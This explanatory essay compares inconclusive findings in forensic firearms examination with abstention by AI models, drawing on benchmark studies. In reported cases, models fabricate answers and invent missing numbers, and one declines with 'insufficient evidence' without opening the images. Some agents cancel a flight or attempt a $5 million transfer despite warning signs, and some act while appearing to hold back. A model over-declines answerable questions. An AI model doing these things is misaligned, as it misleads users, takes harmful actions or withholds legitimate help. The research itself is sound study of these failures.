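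Albright would require examiners to choose between identification and elimination every time, and to rate their confidence on an eight-point scale from a sure identification to a sure elimination. Tests with known answers would show how often each examiner is right at each level of confidence. A court could then hear the decision and an estimate of the chance that it is correct. The best support for this proposal comes from eyewitness research, where confidence in a first identification predicts accuracy well under good conditions.

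The plan depends on examiners adjusting their confidence to the condition of the evidence. Albright models this with corroded or battered cartridge cases. If examiners apply the same standard of similarity to these as to fresh ones, their accuracy at each level of confidence falls, and the estimate given to the court is wrong. If they allow for the damage, the estimate can remain accurate. Albright expects experienced examiners to do this, but says researchers need to test it.

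He also argues that an examiner who declines to answer takes over part of the jury's job. This argument has some merit, because the right cut-off depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and a laboratory has no special authority to weigh a wrongful conviction against a failed prosecution. But for a bullet with hardly any readable marks, the forced choice would be close to random, and a juror might remember the word "identification" and forget the low confidence attached to it.

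Forced choices are much easier to justify in research, where a wrong guess harms nobody. Researchers could ask examiners for their usual conclusion first and a forced choice afterwards. This would measure both normal practice and the information that examiners hold back.

### Performance and conformance

Swofford and colleagues, who work at NIST, keep the inconclusive category but don't try to fit it into an error rate. They begin with two imaginary methods. One gives "inconclusive" for every comparison, and the other identifies every same-source pair and excludes every different-source pair. Both have an error rate of zero, although the first is useless and the second is perfect.

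Error rates work when examiners have only two possible answers. With three, a full description needs a two-by-three table, with a row for each truth and a column for each outcome. Two more imaginary methods show what the error rates leave out:

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 3, same source | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Method 3, different sources | 1% | 40% | 59% |
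| Method 4, same source | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| Method 4, different sources | 1% | 10% | 89% |

Methods 3 and 4 both have false positive and false negative rates of 1% if inconclusive answers are counted in the total. But under method 3 an inconclusive answer is four times as common when the sources differ as when they are the same, so its likelihood ratio is 0.25. Under method 4 the ratio is 4. A juror who started from a 50% chance of a common source should move to 20% after an inconclusive result from method 3 and to 80% after one from method 4.

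Redefining the two error rates can't solve this, because two numbers can't hold all the information in the table. Each row adds up to 100%, so it takes two numbers to describe a row and four to describe the whole table. A different definition only changes which information is lost.

The two-by-three table covers what Swofford and colleagues call method performance, which is how well the results separate same-source from different-source pairs. In this sense, an inconclusive result is neither correct nor incorrect. They distinguish this from method conformance, which is whether the examiner followed the method's rules. An inconclusive result can be appropriate or inappropriate under those rules.

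Suppose a laboratory allows a fingerprint identification only when an examiner finds at least ten matching features (an invented number). An examiner who finds seven and reports "inconclusive" has acted appropriately. Reporting an identification instead would be inappropriate even if the prints came from the same finger, because the laboratory has no test results for identifications based on seven features. Reporting "inconclusive" after finding fourteen would also be inappropriate. An identification based on fourteen would be appropriate even if it later proved wrong, because the laboratory accepted some risk of error when it chose its rule.

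This keeps the useful part of Dror and Scurich's proposal, which is that a supervisor can criticize an examiner for avoiding a decision. But the standard is a written rule instead of a majority vote.

Swofford and colleagues also want a three-by-three table showing how often two examiners reach the same conclusion about the same items. The table requires no ground truth, so a laboratory could compile it from real cases. If examiners often disagree, the pooled performance figures may not apply to the examiner in court, who could be much better or worse than average.

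Conformance can be checked only if there is a precise rule for when to report an inconclusive result. The AFTE scale is too vague for that, so a supervisor often can't show that an inconclusive answer broke the rules. Swofford and colleagues accept that a laboratory without detailed written procedures probably can't support a claim that its results come from a reliable method.

### The response in Texas

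The Texas Forensic Science Commission, which accredits the state's crime laboratories, adopted this approach after a complaint about Nanon Williams's case. A jury convicted Williams of murder in 1995 after a firearms examiner testified that the fatal bullet was .25 caliber, like Williams's gun, and that there was "no way in the world" another man's .22 could have fired it. Later tests showed it was a .22 from the other man's gun. The examiner had given a definite answer that was wrong, but the complaint also questioned whether firearms comparison was reliable in general.

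The commission recommended that laboratories define each conclusion in their reports, state whether they use subcategories of "inconclusive", and include both kinds of table once they have the data. It advised examiners not to quote error rates from published studies as a measure of accuracy in a particular case. It also proposed a task group to examine the benefits of the new reports and the barriers to introducing them.

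The commission had already come across a real version of the always-inconclusive method at a Fort Worth police laboratory, whose policy on proficiency tests, since changed, in effect encouraged examiners to default to "inconclusive." The commission considered such a policy useless for checking analytical ability.

Its report also shows how much the table can change with the task's difficulty. In a commercial proficiency test, examiners compared four bullets with a suspect's gun that had fired none of them. Three came from another gun of the same brand. For these, 19% of the answers nationwide were wrong identifications, 49% were inconclusive and 32% were eliminations. For the fourth bullet, which came from a different brand of gun, 98.2% of the answers were eliminations and 0.4% were identifications. A laboratory that published one table for all its cases would mix these two very different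 tasks. The 18 Texas participants made no wrong identifications, but four bullets are far too few to show that they are better than other examiners.

### Unreadable scans

Medical researchers face the same problem when a scan can't be read. Under STARD, a guideline for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, they should state how they handled indeterminate results. Schuetz and colleagues (2012) reanalyzed studies of heart CT using a stricter principle, "intention to diagnose", which includes every tested patient in the calculation. An unreadable scan counts as a missed case if the patient had the disease and as a false alarm if not, so including these scans can only lower sensitivity and specificity.

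In the bladder cancer scan data that Shinkins and colleagues reanalyzed, about 150 of the 747 patients had cancer, including 10 of the 111 with inconclusive scans. If all 111 count as errors, sensitivity can be at most about 93% and specificity at most about 83%.

No clinic would produce this worst case in practice, because the doctor doesn't know which 10 of the 111 patients have cancer and would presumably treat them all in much the same way. Sending all 111 for further tests would miss none of the 10 cancers but put the other 101 people through unnecessary tests, while sending nobody would miss all 10. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration comes closer to these choices. Researchers calculate the results twice, treating every inconclusive answer first as positive and then as negative, and report the range.

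Some statisticians would use the FDA's approach to evaluate firearms examiners. The Texas Forensic Science Commission thought this made some sense but considered the full tables more useful in court. Under the FDA's approach, the false positive rate for the bullet examiners in the opening table would range from 0.8% to 58%. That range reflects the uncertainty but is too wide to help a judge much.

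Biedermann argues that the medical comparison is flawed because a manufacturer can test a blood kit on samples much like those that hospitals will use, whereas crime-scene evidence varies greatly in quality and each examiner is in effect a different device. This argument holds for blood kits but less so for imaging. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues, 2024) compares firearms examination with mammography, where a trained person also makes a subjective judgment from images.

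### Do examiners use "inconclusive" to be safe?

An examiner who knows that a comparison is a test can avoid a recorded error by answering "inconclusive". To find out how examiners perform when they don't know they are being tested, the Houston laboratory began adding mock cases to their normal work in December 2015. Staff from a separate division fired guns that the police were about to destroy, guns from the laboratory's collection and guns that employees owned. They marked some of the bullets and cartridge cases with ultraviolet ink, which the examiners couldn't see, to track which gun had fired each one.

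By June 2021, 11 examiners had completed 51 such cases, with 570 determinations. *Blind testing in firearms* excludes 12 of these because the ground truth was unknown, and another 29 concerned items such as fragments that nobody could compare. This table covers the other 529:

| Comparison | Same gun: inconclusive | Different guns: inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Bullets | 109 of 192 (57%) | 59 of 72 (82%) |
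| Cartridge cases | 10 of 194 (5%) | 47 of 71 (66%) |
| All | 119 of 386 (31%) | 106 of 143 (74%) |

None of the 304 definite answers was wrong. A second examiner had checked every conclusion, so this result reflects the laboratory's whole procedure, not individual examiners working alone. The percentages give likelihood ratios for an inconclusive result of about 0.69 on bullets and 0.08 on cartridge cases. An inconclusive result was therefore strong evidence that the guns were different for cartridge cases, but only weak evidence for bullets.

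Cramer (2023), in *Iowa State Researchers Blow Whistle on Forensic Science Method*, reports the more serious accusation that firearms experts fail to report evidence that favors the defense. Many crime laboratories are part of a police force, which could unintentionally influence examiners. Houston's laboratory is independent of the police, yet its results show the same imbalance. Six of the 11 examiners had trained at the old police laboratory, but their inconclusive rates did not differ noticeably from the others'. Loyalty to the police therefore seems unlikely to be the main explanation there.

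The Houston tests were not completely blind. Examiners recognized 20% of the bullet comparison items and 18% of the cartridge-case comparisons as tests, according to the Texas Forensic Science Commission. One examiner identified a mock case by the smell of an old gun. The laboratory gave a gift card to anyone who spotted a test, and an examiner who wrongly suspected a real case of being a test had to pay the director a dollar.

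In 2025 Scurich, Albright and colleagues, including the laboratory's director, Peter Stout, used these failures in a reanalysis of the Houston data. Undark reports that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they had realized that a case was a test. If examiners elsewhere do the same, ordinary studies understate the error rates in casework, because examiners who know they are being tested avoid comparisons they would normally decide.

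The evidence for this is thin. Only three of the 11 examiners spotted the tests, and they may already have been more cautious than their colleagues. Nobody chose at random which cases would be recognizable, so an odd-looking bullet could have both revealed the test and been harder to compare. Stout warns that the results may not apply to the country's roughly 900 examiners.

In March 2026, Undark reported objections to the reanalysis. Max Guyll, whose own study of cartridge cases is among those disputed in the reanalysis, told Undark that several issues prevent firm conclusions. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, said the paper had quoted his testimony without important context and that one laboratory's tests were not comparable with national studies. The journal's editor said it had opened an investigation into concerns about the paper, but the journal does not appear to have announced an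 outcome.

Dror went much further than the reanalysis, in the opposite direction, and wrote that the Houston data refute "the validity of the entire enterprise" of such studies. Three examiners are too few to support that claim. The original Houston results also contain no wrong identifications or eliminations in the cases that examiners believed were real, so the results don't suggest that hidden errors are common in casework.

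Scurich and his co-authors also point to a gap between studies, where more than half of the answers can be inconclusive, and casework, where examiners estimate about 20%. But the casework figure comes from *Surveying practicing firearm examiners*, a voluntary survey whose respondents may not remember their cases accurately. Studies also often use deliberately difficult items. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners*, Hicklin, Parks and colleagues (2024) found that rates varied so much with the conditions that they advise against quoting an overall figure. In the study by Guyll and colleagues, where all the examiners knew they were being tested, the inconclusive rate was 21%, about the same as the casework estimate.

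### Hard items and hesitant examiners

Luby and Kadane look for caution differently, by asking whether inconclusive answers cluster on particular items or particular people. For example, eight examiners might each compare the same four pairs of bullets, with a quarter of all answers inconclusive. If two examiners answered "inconclusive" every time and the other six never did, differences between examiners explain the pattern, but if all eight were inconclusive on one pair and definite on the other three, differences between the pairs explain it.

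To measure this in real data, they calculate each examiner's inconclusive rate and each item's inconclusive rate, and then see how widely each set of rates varies. The share they attribute to examiners is

examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance).

It is 1 in the first imaginary case and 0 in the second. Real examiners see different items, however, so one who happened to get several damaged bullets would look hesitant. A statistical model borrowed from school testing corrects for this by giving each examiner a score for willingness to decide and each item a score for how easy it is to decide. The sum of the two scores determines the chance of a definite answer. The "failure rate" in the table below adds the examiners' share of the inconclusive answers to the outright errors.

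| Comparison | Examiners' share, raw | Examiners' share, from the model | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, same finger | 6.5% | 6.7% | 10.6% |
| Fingerprints, different fingers | 15.5% | 20.0% | 4.2% |
| Bullets, same gun | 53% | 37% | 11.6% |
| Bullets, different guns | 74% | 87% | 50.7% |

The bullet rows again leave out examiners who never eliminated a gun on its individual marks. Among those who did, most of the inconclusive answers about different guns seem to depend on the examiner. Some bullet examiners never answered inconclusive, while others did so more than 90% of the time. The low shares for fingerprints don't prove that fingerprint examiners are more consistent, because that study deliberately included prints of very different quality, which increases the item variance.

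The calculation measures how much examiners differ from one another, not how cautious they are, so it finds little difference if everyone in a laboratory follows the same rule against eliminations. For example, the examiners who never eliminated a gun gave almost nothing but inconclusive answers about different guns. The raw calculation attributes only 25% of those answers to the examiners and the model attributes 99.5%, but neither figure is much use when nearly all the answers are the same.

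Biedermann welcomes the attention to individual examiners but objects to treating their share of inconclusive answers as "potential errors". He asks how a proportion of these answers can be errors if no single one is. Luby and Kadane use the term "failure rate" to avoid this problem, and the rate is a reasonable measure of how often someone misses out on a correct answer because of which examiner was chosen. But it would mislead a jury, which could easily take a 50.7% failure rate to mean that examiners match the wrong gun half the time.

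A laboratory could use the same approach to find staff who decline far more often than their colleagues on similar evidence, and then check their work against its written rules. This requires a record of every examiner's answer to every item, which most published studies of forensic comparison don't release.

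## When do AI models decline to answer today?

How often an AI model declines to answer depends more on which model it is than on whether the right answer is among the options. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. When the right answer was listed, abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63% across models. When the researchers replaced it with a wrong one, the rates rose by only 5 percentage points on average.

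A firearms examiner can lower an error rate by declining hard comparisons. AI developers have mostly had an incentive to make their models answer even when unsure, because the best-known AI tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues asked a language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

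Their explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. They prove that after this stage, a model makes false statements at least about twice as often as it makes errors on a simpler task, telling true statements from false ones in an equal mix. That task is easy when the facts follow a pattern, as spelling does. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only guess the ones missing from its training text. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the text is a good estimate of how much is missing. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate the text very poorly.

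Later training could remove these guesses, but the usual tests discourage this because they don't penalize wrong answers, so a model never raises its score by abstaining. If two models are identical except that one abstains when it is unsure and the other guesses, the one that guesses will score higher, and developers compare their models by such scores.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix faults in software, admitting uncertainty scores the same as submitting a fix that doesn't work. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade chat responses out of 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair one with factual errors, so an invented answer can score higher than an honest admission of uncertainty. The survey is small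 and dates from mid-2025, but *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) still lists right-or-wrong scoring among the root causes of overconfidence.

Researchers had tried penalties for wrong answers before, mostly in specialized hallucination tests that didn't tell the model about the penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target openly in the mainstream benchmarks that developers already care about. Without a stated target, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and no model can be best at every level of caution. Stating the target also lets a tester ask the same questions at 50%, 75% and 90% and check whether the model abstains more as the target rises.

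### Objections

Some wrong answers have little to do with missing knowledge. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a test in which models chose between two scientists and answered a separate question about each. Even when Claude Sonnet 4.6 got both separate questions right, it chose the wrong scientist 19.0% of the time with low reasoning effort and 2.6% with high effort. For these questions, more reasoning is a better remedy than more abstention. Kalai and colleagues' theory allows for errors by models that are poor at a task. But their proposed scoring would catch such errors only if the model's confidence were low, and in this test it often stayed high.

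Confidence targets also work only if a model's confidence is a usable guide to whether its answers are correct. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) describes four families of open models that reported the highest confidence in their fabrications. Given one correct answer and one fabrication, the models were more confident in the correct one only about 28% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. If such a model followed an instruction to answer only above 75% confidence, it would tend to give its fabrications and withhold its correct answers. This doesn't seem to be true of all models, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

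The same paper gives two other explanations of hallucination, which it presents as complementary to the one by Kalai and colleagues. The first is a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. They are right, but such a system would answer very few questions. The second explanation is that developers train models on human ratings, and people prefer responses that agree with them. This is a more serious problem for the proposal, because new benchmark scoring would not change what raters prefer.

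### Questions that have no good answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model shouldn't answer directly. These questions fall into six kinds:

- Answer unknown: nobody has established the answer, and more detail wouldn't help.
- False premise: the question assumes something untrue.
- Stale: the answer may have changed since the model's training.
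- Subjective: the answer depends on personal views or experience.
- Underspecified context: a necessary fact is missing.
- Underspecified intent: it is unclear what the person wants to know.

A dog owner might ask how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but not mention the dog's weight. This question is close to an incomplete finding, since the owner can weigh the dog. A question whose answer nobody knows is closer to an indeterminate finding.

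The researchers tested 20 models, mostly from 2024. They counted any response that avoided a definite answer as an abstention, including a caveat or a request for clarification. A small language model classified the responses, with 88% accuracy on a sample that people had labeled. Even by this generous definition, no model did well on every set of questions. Models nearly always abstained when they should have on one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost never did on a set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters performed about equally well.

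More surprisingly, Kirichenko and colleagues found that models abstained less after being trained to reason at length before answering. The two reasoning models in the study abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell even on math and science questions, the subjects such training is meant to improve. The researchers made some of these questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final sentence, and the models often invented the missing numbers. Their written reasoning sometimes expressed doubt, but they still gave a definite final answer.

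One likely cause is that this kind of training uses problems with a single checkable answer, so a model gets little practice with questions it should leave open. In a separate comparison of successive versions of one model, abstention fell after the stage that rewarded checkable answers. Instructions on when to abstain made models abstain more often without causing many unnecessary abstentions, though the researchers doubt that this fixes the underlying problem. But the main finding rests on only two pairs of models, and results were mixed when the researchers varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1.

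### Recent models

Reasoning doesn't always prevent abstention in newer models. Wilcox and colleagues ran all eight of their models at high reasoning effort, and one still abstained on most questions. They asked each of 194 questions, based on research papers about the Arctic, three times with the right answer listed and three times with it removed. The last two columns below are calculated from their published scores and apply to the version that lists the right answer.

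| Model | Abstained, right answer listed | Abstained, right answer removed | Right, of all questions | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 31% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 40% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 45% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 56% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 57% | 60% |
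| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% | 58% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% | 52% |

Ranked by accuracy alone, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol is the best of these models and Astra is second to last. If a wrong answer loses a point, Astra comes first with about 31 points per 100 questions, and Sol gets about 15. Kalai and colleagues describe how scoring by accuracy alone causes this distortion.

Every model looks worse once the right answer is removed. Sol picked the right option 58% of the time when it was available, so it could often recognize it. When that option was removed, Sol nearly always picked a wrong one instead of abstaining. The models' abstention seems to reflect a general level of caution more than a check on whether any option is correct. However, some of the "wrong" answers may be defensible, because AI models wrote and checked the questions and no Arctic expert reviewed them.

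A cautious model can also decline to answer before it has looked at the evidence. *EarthRecord* (2026) reports a test in which models used software tools to answer questions about four decades of satellite images. On questions that required recognizing something in the images, GPT-6 Astra answered "insufficient evidence" in 38.8% of runs, typically after two tool calls and mostly without opening an image. Astra declined 25 of these questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time.

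Opus 5.5 abstained in 35 of the 36 runs where the evidence really was insufficient, nearly matching Astra's 36, but in only 4.2% of the recognition runs, so it wasn't simply more willing to guess. A radiologist who hadn't opened the images would have to report an incomplete examination, but Astra's answer gave the impression that it had completed its examination.

### Knowing the most and guessing the least

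Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that penalizes wrong answers. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering, and models answer without searching the web. The instructions say to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. The net score runs from −100 to 100:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions.

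A partly right answer or an abstention counts as 0. The researchers also report a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model didn't get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained).

In the original results, from November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. But GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions and its net score was around −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, although its accuracy was only 36%. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The real model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions.

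In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions from its AA-Omniscience test that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. This lowered most models' scores, so the old and new figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, the leaders on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* score far above last year's. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, so a model that never answered would no longer rank near the top.

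Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Carbon has the best net score and a published hallucination rate of 11%, which works out at about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 therefore gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it isn't among the top three on net score, so it can't have got more than about 48% right.

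Which of these models is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 leads Carbon by 68 to 59. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, Carbon scores about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. With a penalty of 1, the best strategy is to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A model that does so will still make many mistakes, so Fable 5.1's guesses don't necessarily break the rules. The instructions don't define "confident", so the test can't distinguish a model that misjudges its chance of being right from one that has a lower threshold for answering.

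### Exam questions with missing details

Doctors often have to work with an incomplete history. To imitate this, *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to delete essential details from medical exam questions and added an explicit option to abstain. Human reviewers judged abstaining appropriate for 77.6% of a sample of the altered questions. The tested model abstained on only 13.2% of those.

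When the model did abstain, the reviewers agreed with it 71.4% of the time. Machcha and colleagues conclude that it rarely abstains unnecessarily, but a model that abstained at random would have done about as well, because 77.6% of the questions called for abstention. The sample also seems to have been tiny. The percentages fit a set of 49 questions, 38 of which called for abstention. The model would have abstained on seven, five of them correctly.

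The researchers also measured uncertainty by counting how many answer options a model had to keep to be 90% sure of including the right one. Offering the option to abstain increased this number far more than deleting essential details did. Some of the increase may come from adding another option to the list. Still, a model that is affected more by a question's format than by the loss of essential facts can't be relied on to recognize when a patient's history is incomplete. The models in the study, such as GPT-4.1, are now old.

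### Giving the right reason

Many AI systems answer from documents that a search tool supplies, and these documents can be flawed. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice the flaws. They call this "selective refusal", although they measure abstention. They started with questions that the leading models had all answered correctly and introduced six kinds of flaw. The models had to answer or give a code for the reason they couldn't. The table shows average results for questions based on a single document.

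| Flaw | Example | Answered anyway | Gave the right reason | Said "missing information" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "The company" could be the British or the Dutch East India Company | 50% | 31% | 13% |
| Contradiction | Revenue is both $10 million and $12 million | 12% | 83% | 2% |
| Missing information | The chief executive's name is absent | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| False premise | A question about a "Mars division" that doesn't exist | 4% | 53% | 40% |
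| Wrong level of detail | A city's average income, from two salaries | 6% | 8% | 82% |
| Not a factual question | Which painting is more beautiful, from their dimensions | 10% | 50% | 36% |

Models mostly gave the right reason when the documents contradicted each other or left something out. For the last three flaws in the table, they usually recognized that something was wrong but often gave "missing information" as the reason. That mistake matters because the user's next step depends on the reason. If a system reports missing information about the Mars division, the user may look for documents that don't exist. An ambiguous question needs only a short clarification from the user, but half the time the models picked a meaning without asking.

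Muhamed and colleagues conclude that detecting a flaw and identifying it are separate skills. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it declined more than 60% of those it could have answered. Its stated reason for declining was right only 54.1% of the time. The best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, both abstained and gave the right reason on 73.0% of the flawed questions. That fell to 36.1% when it had several documents to read, and no model reached 50% on that task. These are 2025 models, and extra reasoning improved Claude 4 Sonnet's result by less than one percentage point.

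### Agents that should stop

An AI agent uses software tools to carry out tasks, so failing to abstain can have consequences that an apology won't undo. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, one task is sound and the other differs only by a single change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, conflicting instructions, a broken tool or a risk that appears partway through. To pass, an agent must do the first task and explicitly decline or ask for clarification on the second. An agent that always acts or always stops scores zero, and one that chooses between the two at random can't score above 25%.

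The best results were 59.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 59.4% for Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini was better at acting on sound tasks (it passed 90.5%), and Opus was better at stopping on unsound ones (79.0%). On average, the models passed 80.6% of the sound tasks and 59.1% of the unsound ones. They did best when they lacked a necessary tool and worst when two pieces of evidence conflicted. They were no more careful with tasks that would change something, such as sending money, than with tasks that only required a report.

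Liu and colleagues sorted the runs in which an agent should have stopped into four outcomes:

| Took the action? | Said it was declining? | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 59.9% |
| No | No | 17.8% |
| Yes | No | 19.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 2.6% |

An agent that stops without saying so does no direct damage, but the user doesn't learn that anything is wrong. The rarest and worst outcome is that the agent acts while the user believes it held back. In one task, seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. In another, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. When the warning sign appeared during a task, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had received it in a tool's output, so most of these failures weren't due to a lack of information.

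The tests predate the models released in the second half of 2026. Better prompts may also help. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports that defensive prompts raised GPT 5.4 Mini's average abstention rate on faulty instructions for robots from about 12% to 82%. This gain is useful only if the robot still follows sound instructions, which is why Liu and colleagues test tasks in pairs.

### Refusals that look like wrong answers

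A policy refusal can distort a test result even more than a badly chosen penalty. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, separate classifiers screened every prompt for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. A flagged prompt never reached the model. Depending on the settings, the user got a refusal or an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how the testing company Vals AI scored the model both ways:

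| Test | Opus 4.8 answers the refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18%, 2nd place | 55.56%, 94th place |
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the drop corresponds to about 75 questions that the classifiers blocked and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. The two models together answered only 6.82% of the questions wrong. Even if Fable 5 gave all of those wrong answers, it was right on at least 89% of the questions that reached it. The 55.56% score therefore mostly reflects the share of questions that reached Fable 5. Anyone who read it as a measure of knowledge would conclude that Fable 5 knows less science than experts with PhDs, who score 65% according to Artificial Analysis.

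The higher score isn't a clean measure of Fable 5 either, because it combines the results of two models. Users could also have trouble telling which model answered. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log but not in the answer.

Testers using AA-Omniscience could make the opposite mistake. The benchmark puts all unanswered questions in one category and doesn't penalize them, so a policy refusal on a health question would lower a model's hallucination rate just as an abstention for lack of knowledge would. The same refusal would count as ignorance on GPQA Diamond. Testers could avoid both errors by publishing separate counts of right answers, wrong answers, abstentions and refusals.

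## What would graded abstention look like in an AI system?

An AI system with graded abstention would choose from a short, fixed list of non-final answers, each giving the user a reason and a next step. Researchers have already classified the reasons for declining a question, and some commercial systems have a third output between answering and declining.

### Reasons for declining

Wen and colleagues divide their three grounds for abstaining (the question, the model's knowledge and human values) into ten reasons. In their examples, "What causes the symptoms?" is incomplete, no one can know what the fastest transport will be in 2050, and a model may not know enough to answer a question about a little-known artist. They also allow for partial abstention, as when a model says it can't answer but then offers a guess, but some systems use a cut-off to turn partial abstention into a full answer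 or a full refusal.

Brahman and colleagues published another classification in 2024 with CoCoNot, a set of about 1,000 test requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out. The classification separates incomplete, unsupported, indeterminate and unsafe requests, among others. An unsupported request is one the system isn't equipped for, such as a question about a picture for a text-only model. Indeterminate requests include questions nobody can answer and questions of opinion.

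These names resemble the ones in medicine but cover different cases. *VISTA* (2025), a paper on evaluating conversations, reproduces an "incomplete" request from CoCoNot that asks when Amelia Earhart became a famous pastry chef. The user has no missing fact to supply, and the model can answer definitely that she was a pilot and never a famous pastry chef. *VISTA* leaves incomplete and indeterminate requests out of its abstention test because CoCoNot's model replies to them contain no explicit refusal or doubt.

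von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, point out that earlier classifications often covered only what a model should not do and ignored what it cannot do. Their own has 16 categories for both, and one reply can belong to several. That is realistic, since a model may lack a source and also face a rule against answering, but the user then needs to know which problem to deal with. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, found that the two kinds of declining are distinct inside models but not independent, so developers who change one should test the other.

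Most tests of abstention have no category for a graded answer. Suppose a household robot says a cup is "most likely red". *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) counts this as an answer, and so does *TRAPSBench* (2026), which accepts any hedged reply that commits to something. Kirichenko and colleagues would probably count it as an abstention, because their definition of abstention includes expressions of uncertainty. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), which covers questions that an image can't answer, has a better design. It distinguishes refusals based on the evidence from other refusals, and separately flags replies that both refuse and try to answer.

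### A third output for unusable images

Eye-screening software has been able to report an exam as incomplete since 2018, when the FDA authorized IDx-DR. The device screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. A clinic worker photographs each eye twice, and the software reports that it detected more than mild disease, that it did not, or that the image quality was insufficient. No doctor reviews the images at that point, and the manufacturer reports that over 1,000 clinics have the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

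The FDA's summary of the main trial, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, gives enough detail to calculate what each output means. A separate group of experts graded better photographs of the same eyes to establish who had the disease.

| Output | Has the disease | Does not have it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 | 8.3 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 | 0.14 |
| Insufficient quality | 10 | 28 | 1.1 |
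| All | 208 | 649 | |

An "insufficient quality" result is almost no evidence of whether the patient has the disease. Of the 38 patients who got it, 26% had retinopathy, compared with 24% of those with readable images. The result is still useful because the clinic must then immediately retest the patient or refer them to an eye specialist. If drops have already widened the patient's pupils and the software still can't give a result, the patient should see a specialist, because a cataract or serious retinal disease may be the reason.

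The software also gives the operator feedback on image quality. About 35% of the trial's participants needed at least one more attempt, but only about 4% ended without a result, so the third output mostly served as a prompt to try again. If a clinic refers all 38 patients without a result, it sends 183 of the 208 people with the disease to a specialist, or 88%. If it mistakenly treats those patients as healthy, the share falls to 83%, even though the software and its results are the same.

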